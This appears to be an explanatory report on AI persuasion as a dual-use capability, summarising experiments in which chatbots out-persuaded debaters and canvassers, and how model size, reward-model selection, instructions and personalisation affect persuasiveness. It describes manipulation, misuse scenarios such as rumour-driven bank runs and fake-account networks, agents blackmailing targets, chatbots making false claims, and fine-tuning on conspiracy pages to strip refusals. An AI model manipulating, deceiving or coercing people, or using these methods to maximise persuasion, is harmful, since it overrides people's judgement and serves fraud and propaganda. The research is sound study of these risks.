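# Persuasion, social forecasting and cascade modelling by general-purpose AI, and their misuse

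## The four capabilities and why they are dual-use

General-purpose AI is software that can perform many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, translating documents and writing computer code. It can also argue a case in conversation, predict how a population will answer a survey, simulate the spread of a rumour, and pursue a goal through a long series of steps. These four capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Charities, health agencies and governments have uses for all of them, and so do fraudsters, covert propagandists and market manipulators. The term "dual-use" is also common in biology and chemistry, where the same research can lead to a medicine or a weapon.

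Most such software is built around a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes how developers build one. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. Developers then shape the model's behaviour through post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training can push the same underlying model towards refusing dangerous requests or towards persuading people.

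A model by itself responds to what someone types. In an AI agent, developers have connected a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a way to run code, so that the system can pursue a goal through many steps. An agent asked to organise a conference can search for venues, write to them, read the replies and change the plan if a booking falls through.

### One task for each capability

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted by text with either a model or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The model, which was instructed to supply concrete facts about what a donation achieves, raised more than the canvassers did. Other researchers have used similar conversations to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. The same skill would serve fraud if the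 charity were a sham, or disinformation if the targeted belief were well founded. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a shortage of human workers to hold the conversations used to limit such schemes.

Prediction covers both people's responses and events, such as whether a government will fall before June. To predict responses, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 answer survey questions as many different simulated Americans, some shown one message and some another. They used the difference between the two groups' answers to forecast the message's effect on real people. A health agency could use this method to choose between drafts of a vaccination appeal before paying for a trial. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccines.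 Event forecasts can likewise help a relief agency move supplies before a crisis or help a propagandist time a rumour to coincide with one.

In a cascade, each person's or firm's action makes others more likely to do the same, as when depositors queue at a bank because they see other depositors queuing. Researchers model cascades by starting a behaviour somewhere in a network of simulated people and watching how far it spreads. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* reports that Yang and colleagues ran a million simulated users on imitations of Reddit and X to study herd behaviour and the spread of information. It lists testing policies and platform designs among the hoped-for uses of such simulations. A typical task would be to estimate how many accounts will repeat a false story about a bank if ten particular accounts post it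 first. A regulator could use such estimates to place a correction where it will stop the story, and someone who has bet against the bank could use them to choose the ten accounts.

Planning over long periods means working out a strategy of many steps and carrying it through with little human guidance. An agent running a six-week vaccination drive might find the districts with low uptake, write the appeals, book the advertising, read each week's figures and move the money to whatever is working. An agent with a different goal could use the same routine to run a network of fake accounts and replace the ones that a platform removes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that an agent can do more than write to its targets, for instance by ordering them presents or blackmailing them.

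The vaccine case shows most clearly why the good and bad uses are so hard to separate. If a model ranks posts by their predicted effect on people's willingness to get vaccinated, a health agency can use the posts at the top of the list and an anti-vaccine campaigner can use those at the bottom. Steve Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at Queensland University of Technology, points out that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages may still rank messages that somebody else has written. The request doesn't always reveal the user's purpose, since either side could ask "which of these will worried parents find most convincing?" Removing the ability would remove both uses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that measures against manipulation will probably also limit educational, emotional and commercial applications.

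Unlike a fraudster, though, a charity can usually say who it is and what it wants. Disclosing its use of AI may also make the charity little less persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in how far a chatbot moved people when it presented itself as a human to some and as an AI to others. So there is some room to restrict concealment without restricting the ability to persuade.

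### From capability to harm

To do damage with a capability, someone has to choose a goal, find a message or action that would serve it, get this in front of people, and change what those people do. This change in behaviour may then set off a wider reaction.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example has 100,000 customers, and a hostile trader has a story that convinces 8% of the people who read it. If 2% of customers read the story and 25% of those it convinces move their money, it reaches 2,000 customers, convinces 160 and leads to 40 withdrawals. A model that made the story twice as persuasive would raise withdrawals to 80. Ten times as many readers would raise them to 400. Whether 40 or 400 withdrawals frighten the remaining customers depends on who can see them.

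Most tests examine one link in this chain. Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, note that voters must receive a message before they can accept it, and that research on AI persuasion has mostly measured acceptance. Study participants read the message because researchers pay them to. Some tests are narrower still. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for rating the persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly by asking people how persuasive its messages seemed, because such ratings rarely match how persuasive messages actually are.

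Changing people's opinions is also not the same as changing their behaviour. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore asked participants to commit money as well as state their views.

The wider reaction is the link that tests of single messages are least able to catch. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a government agency that invites public comments on a proposed rule. One comment written with AI help harms nobody, but a million coherent, polite, rule-abiding comments can swamp the staff who must read them, even though each would pass a safety check. The agency can also no longer treat a well-argued letter as a sign that a citizen cared enough to work on it. The paper also acknowledges that easier writing and coordination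 could make new and better institutions possible.

### How experiments measure an effect

The standard tool for the middle of the chain is the randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treated group, which is exposed to persuasion, or a control group, which is given something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the persuasion.

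Suppose everyone then rates agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the average is 50 in the control group and 58 in the treated group. The persuasive effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points, which persuasion studies usually report as 8 percentage points. Relative to the control average, this is a rise of 16 per cent, not 8 per cent. It also does not mean that 8 people in 100 changed their minds, since the effect would be the same if everyone moved by 8 points or if a tenth of the group moved by 80 and the rest did not move.

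The control group matters even when researchers know where people started. If both groups started at 48, the treated group rose by 10 points and the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the persuasion accounts for only 8 of the 10 points.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert an effect into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If it is 25 points here, the 8-point effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations, which researchers can compare with a result from a five-point scale.

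Random assignment never produces perfectly matched groups, and a confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 8-point estimate, from 4.9 to 11.1. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. With only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from −1.8 to 17.8. Because that range includes zero, the experiment could not rule out that the persuasion had no effect. The interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between the participants and the public or between the experimental setting and ordinary life.

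Interpreting a reported effect requires knowing what the points measure and what the control group did. For a yes-or-no outcome, an effect of 8 percentage points means 8 more supporters in every 100 people. In the Save the Children experiment, one point meant one extra penny per person. Chen and colleagues showed their control group an unrelated video, and Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs a chat about a neutral topic, so both measured the whole effect of the persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that already favoured one side, so their figures measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The same chatbot would probably appear less persuasive in that comparison than in the other two.

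### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

An effect of 8 points doesn't show how the persuader achieved it. Three fundraising chatbots might each move the average from 50 to 58 using different methods. One accurately describes what £5 buys. Another invents a starving child. The third detects that the donor is lonely and hints, without saying anything false, that decent people would think less of someone who refused.

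Many researchers would call the true account rational persuasion because it offers reasons that a person can, in the terms of *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), consciously evaluate. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. They class deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Deception does not require a lie, since a careful selection of true facts can also mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats the intention to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false as central to deception.

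Researchers dispute almost every part of these definitions. Some use "persuasion" for all influence through communication, including manipulation, while others reserve it for rational influence, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes in its review of the field. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) finds deception or trickery in every definition it compares from medicine, politics and law, whereas *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) holds that some manipulation involves no deception. It treats manipulation as covert, but records an objection from the philosopher Michael Klenk that it need not be. Klenk seems to have a point, since people can see that a relative is playing on their guilt and still give in.

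Intent is harder to define, since it is unclear what it would mean for a program to intend anything. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a proposal to ascribe intent to a system when its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning towards an objective. This would distinguish a chatbot that misleads by accident from one that misleads regularly because doing so helps it achieve its objective.

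Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself, regardless of the outcome, because it overrides the person's own judgement. A clumsy attempt to manipulate someone into buying an unsuitable toothpaste is objectionable on their account but probably lawful under the Act.

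Some experiments also conflate persuasion with manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so all three fundraising chatbots would score alike. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict the size of the change. A developer who trains a model to use fewer manipulative tactics therefore cannot assume that it will be less persuasive, and a model that barely shifts opinion in a trial may still be using manipulative tactics.

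## How persuasive current models are compared with people

Until mid-2025, most evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Larger studies with newer models have since found AI more persuasive than people, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. This lead was measured in typed conversations between strangers, and most of it disappears within months.

### The earlier finding of parity

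A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang pooled the results of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI and human communicators did equally well at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) examined the same question for language models alone. They searched five databases up to May 2025 and kept only experiments that compared a model directly with human communicators and reported enough statistics to calculate an effect. Seven of the 112 papers they screened qualified, providing 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants in total. The pooled difference favoured the models by 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval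 −0.05 to 0.09), which is half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

The individual results varied a good deal more than this average suggests. Roughly three quarters of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. Only five comparisons involved a live exchange. When Hölbling and colleagues put format, model and topic into one equation, AI did better against people in live conversation than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But the same equation ranked the GPT-3 models above GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and the researchers warn that an equation with so many terms may be fitting noise when there are only 12 results.

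Older models, mostly writing short texts, were therefore about as persuasive as people. This did not establish how a newer model would compare with a skilled human persuader in a live argument.

### Debaters, canvassers and laypeople

Hackenburg and colleagues ran that contest in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The experiments produced 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments covered ten stances on UK policy, and the fourth was the Save the Children test.

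In the policy experiments, each participant rated a stance on three scales from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. Software randomly assigned participants to an AI arguing for the stance, a person arguing for it or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants what kind of partner they had, although long, almost instant replies may have revealed the AI.

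The AI persuaders were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o) and two versions of Claude Opus (4.1 and 4.6), with different models in different experiments. In the policy experiments, they all had instructions to persuade by supplying information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The selected laypeople had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, which also served as their practice. The elite debaters had competed at world championships, and each held about five practice conversations, lasting roughly an hour and a half in total, to get used to the chat window and the kind of person they would be talking to. The professional canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had held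 a median of about 10,000 conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the list of issues a week in advance. Experts could also win cash bonuses of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The canvassers in this table were persuasive too, moving participants 6.9 points relative to the control group. Someone who would have rated a stance 50 after the neutral chat would, on average, have rated it about 57 after talking to a canvasser and about 63 after talking to the AI.

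Better persuaders narrowed the gap with the AI but did not close it. The tournament winners came closer to the AI than random laypeople did, and the debaters came closer still. The canvassers, despite their experience, did about as well as the tournament winners. Persuaders of the same type typically differed from one another by about a point or less, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who outdid the AI.

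The human persuaders' choice of approach also doesn't seem to explain why they were less persuasive than the AI. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than the humans in them.

Dropout could have distorted the comparison if the people who left differed from those who stayed. About 5 per cent of participants in the policy experiments left after meeting their partner but before the final rating, and in the first two experiments fewer people left the AI conversations than the human ones. The researchers recalculated the AI's lead under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and it remained above zero.

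The chat window probably helped the AI. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and they also stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker can paste in a prepared answer, so the AI's measured lead may be somewhat larger than its lead over a well-equipped campaign office.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes the change since the meta-analysis to newer models and live conversation. Both explanations are plausible, but the newer studies used both, so they can't show how much each contributed.

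### What coaching achieved

Until this point the debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. In the second experiment, 43 of them used a coaching tool that showed them their past results, let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, and showed them what the AI would have written at important moments.

The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Coaching may have helped a little, since the uncoached debaters had trailed by 6.0 points when compared only with the AI conversations in the first experiment. (The 4.6 in the table pools AI conversations from several experiments.) But the coached and uncoached conversations took place in different experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned between them, so some of the improvement could have come from the change of participants or models.

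The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. On this evidence, an organisation's volunteers would still be less persuasive than a rival's chatbot even after training.

### Real money

The donation experiment matters because donating, unlike giving a rating, costs participants money. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistent performer in the earlier experiments, with 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK. The cause suited the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

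Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation from the £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, while a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The difference was 14.7 pence, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The AI persuaded 6 more people in every 100 to give something than the canvassers did, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

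Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect a general good feeling from having been convinced. Even so, the ratings give no evidence that people found the AI cold and tolerated it because it was well informed.

The sums were small, and the money was a bonus from the study, whereas AppcoUK's actual donors gave an average of about £36 each of their own money. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than setting up a monthly payment, and the ranking of persuaders might be different for the harder decision. The AI also had instructions based on earlier research into what makes people act, so a small charity that simply asked a chatbot to raise money might get a weaker result.

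### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their stances again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points.

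The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the original conversation, when participants received another £1 and decided again how much of it to give. This was true both of those who had talked to the AI and of those who had talked to a canvasser.

A campaign that wanted the full 13 points on polling day would therefore need to hold its conversations shortly beforehand or repeat them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations increase the effect, sustain it or annoy people.

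At least part of the original shift was probably real, since 1.9 points of it remained after ten months. If participants had only been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, the effect should have worn off by then. This evidence is a little weaker than the rest because the researchers preregistered the four main experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, but did not preregister the follow-up.

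### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Few campaigns have champion debaters, and most reach voters through advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with campaign advertising in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about two American policies: raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, whereas the UK policy experiments used average ratings on a scale, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

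The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and used four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On college fees, a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 points compared with an unrelated video. The chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

On the minimum wage, a technical fault meant that participants saw a blank page instead of the human video. The researchers instead used the effect of a similar advertisement from the 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants. The adjustment lowered the advertisement's estimated effect from 9.7 points to 5.9, but both figures are below the chatbots' 13.6.

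In that 2025 study, an older Claude model had done no better than human campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that general progress in AI has made models substantially more persuasive. Their comparison is less evenly matched than the one with debaters, because the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, while the person in the video had a minute at most and could not answer questions. The experiment shows that a chat with a current model persuades more than an advertisement of ordinary length, but it did not test how the same advocate would have done with seven turns of conversation.

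The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models with each other and had 6,157 participants. Each chatbot argued against what the participant already believed. Some chatbots were told simply to persuade, and others to persuade with information, as in the UK experiments.

| Model | Overall effect (points) | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
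| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first overall and Grok last. Claude had also led on both policies in the first experiment, and a Claude model was the strongest performer in the UK experiments, so the result is somewhat consistent across research groups. The order of the other models is less certain, because the standard errors on these figures run from about 2 to 5 points, and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than Grok on the minimum wage in the first experiment.

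The ranking also depends on the instruction. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the information instruction. A test using only the information instruction would have measured about half of the persuasive effect GPT-5 could achieve. The UK policy experiments used that type of instruction for every model, so they may have underestimated GPT-5.4 if it reacts as GPT-5 did.

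All four models had larger effects when they argued for the more liberal position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26.2 people in 100 towards the liberal position and 11.8 towards the conservative one. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so conservatives heard the liberal arguments and liberals heard the conservative ones. The difference may therefore have arisen because the conservatives in this sample were easier to move, rather than because the models argue better for liberal positions.

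Refusals offered almost no protection. Every chatbot in the first experiment agreed to argue its assigned side. In the second, the researchers found only one conversation in which Claude declined to persuade and set out both sides instead.

### Voters in three countries

People often hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on college fees. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could shift views on candidates. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. They instructed the chatbot to be polite and factual. Participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

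In the US experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters towards him by 2.3 points, according to Czarnek in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, or by 1.5 points, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive.

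The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the US experiment. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports shifts of roughly 10 points among voters who had favoured the other side, with 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. Lin's *Governing AI Persuasion* reports that in Canada, 1 in 11 people who talked to a chatbot for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, switched their stated vote to him, compared with 1 in 13 for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. In the US experiment, the conversations seldom changed how anyone planned to vote.

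This may depend more on how far people had already made up their minds than on their nationality. In the same project, about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and their opinions moved more than those of any other group. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. The campaign between Trump and Harris was enormous, so few Americans can have heard much about either candidate that was new to them.

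Much of the chatbot's persuasive effect came from citing facts. When the researchers stopped it from doing so, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. Some of the claims it presented as facts were false, and in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported the opposing candidates.

According to Science in Poland, the study found that the US effects were about four times as large as those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, also compare these effects with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Chen, Kalla and Le object that such comparisons take the advertising figure from older experiments with different participants and settings. The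 objection is fair, though their own minimum-wage comparison has a milder form of the same weakness. Their college-fees experiment tested the chatbots and the video on the same pool of people, and the chatbots' effect was only about one and a half times the video's. The fourfold figure is best treated as a rough guide.

Vargiu and Nai found that about a third of the US effect remained a month later. In the UK policy experiments, about a seventh remained after five to ten months. The subjects and scales differ, but both results are consistent with much of the effect fading within weeks and a small part lasting for most of a year.

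### Volunteers, strangers and typed messages

All of these experiments guaranteed the persuader an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour to take part in the conversation. The AI's lead appeared in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, so it does not depend on one unusual type of participant. It also appeared in people's first sessions, before they had any practice at being persuaded. But people who would never sign up to discuss policy with a stranger are missing from all the subgroups, and they may be harder to persuade.

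The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to. Much persuasion by text takes place between friends, or between doctors and their patients, and messages within such relationships can be unusually effective. A daughter who texts her father to ask him to vote has an advantage that the champion debaters and chatbots lacked. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who were not tested as groups, might also have done better than the debaters and canvassers.

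Typing probably put people at a further disadvantage, because most people speak much faster than they type. In person, they could also use their voice, face and standing. Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that this would change the result much. Political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding shows how persuasive a person would be compared with an AI that can also talk.

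The outcomes are mostly self-reported. Lin's Canadian voters changed their answers in a questionnaire, but nobody observed how they voted. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, and in which the information-heavy conversations that shift opinions well did less to prompt political action. Their donation experiment shows that AI can also out-persuade professionals when money is involved, but participants could give at most £1. They caution that the result may differ for a vote, a large or recurring donation, or a decision to follow public-health advice.

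## What makes a model persuasive

The contests with debaters and canvassers tested each model's size, training, instructions and reply speed together. To find out which of these matters, researchers have to vary them separately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did so in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated one of 707 political stances from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and then rated the stance again.

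Software randomly chose the model, its instructions and whether it received personal information about the participant, so the researchers could estimate how much each contributed to persuasion. The newest models in the study were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are now more than a year old, so the comparisons between causes will probably stay accurate longer than the exact scores.

### Model size

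A model's size here means the amount of computing used in its pre-training. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved people by about 1 point. Llama 3.1 405B, which took roughly 5,000 times as much computing, moved them by nearly 9. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 1.6 points, so each further gain from size takes much more computing than the last.

Larger models usually also have better post-training, which could explain some of the trend. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify, identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, persuasiveness still rose by 1.8 points with each tenfold increase in size. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own undisclosed methods, the gain was 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9), so size was a poor guide to how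 persuasive a commercial model would be.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe both are the same size. Their trend line predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing. The comparison suggests that post-training can matter more than a very large increase in size, but the prediction extends well beyond the models they tested, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions.

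### Training a model to persuade

The researchers then tried post-training aimed at persuasion, starting with imitation. They picked out about 9,000 conversations in which participants had changed their views more than their starting views and backgrounds would predict, and trained open models to produce similar ones. This added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The second method used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers built it from 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. They cut each conversation into fragments (the first exchange, the first two exchanges, and so on) and trained GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and how the participant would rate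 the conversation. These extra tasks made it less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data.

In a live conversation, the reward model's scores determine which reply the participant sees. Suppose a participant opposes banning cars from the town centre and writes that a ban would kill the shops. The persuading model drafts 12 replies, including one with sales figures from towns that have tried a ban and another with a story about a child who can now cycle to school. The reward model scores each draft for its predicted effect on the participant, given the conversation so far. If the sales figures score 61, the story 56 and the other drafts less, the software sends the reply with the sales figures and discards the other 11. When the participant answers, the persuading model drafts 12 more.

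Using a reward model to choose among drafts raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 points to 9.0. The increase of 3.0 points is 51 per cent of the original effect, which is the source of the study's headline gain of "as much as 51%" from post-training. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B gained 2.1 points, or 28 per cent. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts are too similar for the choice to make much difference.

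With the reward model's help, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with modest computers could therefore build strong persuaders and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The warning is reasonable, but the reward model was expensive to make. It was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone without such data would have to collect it or find a substitute, such as simulated respondents. This is one reason the UK AI Security Institute keeps most transcripts from the 2026 contests private. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that transcripts labelled with how much each person was persuaded could help others train persuasion models.

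A smaller experiment found more benefit in training a model to imitate persuasive arguments. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its makers had altered to refuse less, and trained it in three stages. The first stage used web pages promoting conspiracy theories, because without it the model still refused to write persuasively. The second used examples of persuasive arguments. The third used preference optimisation, which shows the model two arguments for the same claim and pushes it towards the one that had persuaded people more.

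In the study, 835 Americans read a text on each of ten issues, with different groups reading texts from different training stages. On the study's own scale of agreement, opinions moved by 0.10 after the conspiracy stage, 0.18 after the imitation stage and 0.19 after preference optimisation, compared with 0.06 for neutral texts. The imitation stage added 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimisation added no detectable effect, possibly because it reused the imitation stage's data and left the model little more to learn.

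This result is uncertain for three reasons. Training on conspiracy pages may have made the model a worse writer, in which case some of the later gain only restored lost ability. The researchers did not preregister the study. Texts by GPT-4 also did no better than the neutral ones, which is odd because single messages by the related GPT-4o moved people by 6 points in the *Science* study. Both studies show that training can make a small model more persuasive, but their results conflict on whether imitation is enough.

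### Instructions

Changing a model's instructions takes far fewer resources than training it. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific ones. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, especially facts the participant was unlikely to know. It raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a 27 per cent increase.

Instructions to argue like a parliamentary debater, or to choose freely among all the strategies, each added a little over 1 point. Telling stories and pointing out that other people agree made no difference on average. Two well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, lost 0.8 points, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, lost 1.5. Both may still work when people use them, because an AI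 may be bad at these techniques, or listeners may not care whether a program seems to understand them.

The best instruction also depends on the model, since GPT-5, as the previous section described, did much worse when told to persuade with information.

### The dispute over personalisation

Personalisation means fitting a message to data about the person who receives it. It has worried the public more than any of the factors above, partly because of claims made about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica after the votes of 2016. The evidence is mixed on how much more persuasive it makes a message.

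The case for a large effect draws on *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025). According to Dalmiere and colleagues, 900 people took part, GPT-4 succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time when it had personal information, and its odds of persuading were 81.2 per cent higher than those of human persuaders without such information. The two percentages look like the same result in different forms. Raising even odds (1 to 1) by 81.2 per cent gives 1.812 to 1, a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4 per cent.

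The 81.2 per cent gain could have come from personalisation, from the persuader being an AI, or from both, because GPT-4 had the data and the human persuaders did not. Dalmiere and colleagues attribute the gain to personalisation, but isolating that effect requires comparing the same model with and without the data. Matz and colleagues (2024), whose work Dalmiere and colleagues also review, made this kind of comparison in four studies with 1,788 people and found that personalised messages by ChatGPT had significantly more influence than generic ones.

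The *Science* study made the same kind of comparison on a far larger scale and tried three methods. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. The other two used personal data, including age, gender, education, ideology and party, to train the persuading model or the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, a relative gain of about 5 per cent. No method added more than 1 point.

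Personalisation helps, but in these political conversations it helped much less than a good instruction did. One reason may be that people respond to the same arguments in broadly similar ways, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. Another may be that a model without personal data can still respond to the objections a participant types, which makes the data partly redundant. That would help to reconcile the small effect with the studies of single messages, where the model has no other way to learn about the reader.

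The result covers only data from a short questionnaire about strangers. It doesn't show what a persuader could do with someone's purchases, medical worries or two years of private chats. Dalmiere and colleagues found no detectable effect from personalised GPT-4 texts, but they didn't test AI texts without personalisation, so their study doesn't settle the question either.

### Conversation or a single message

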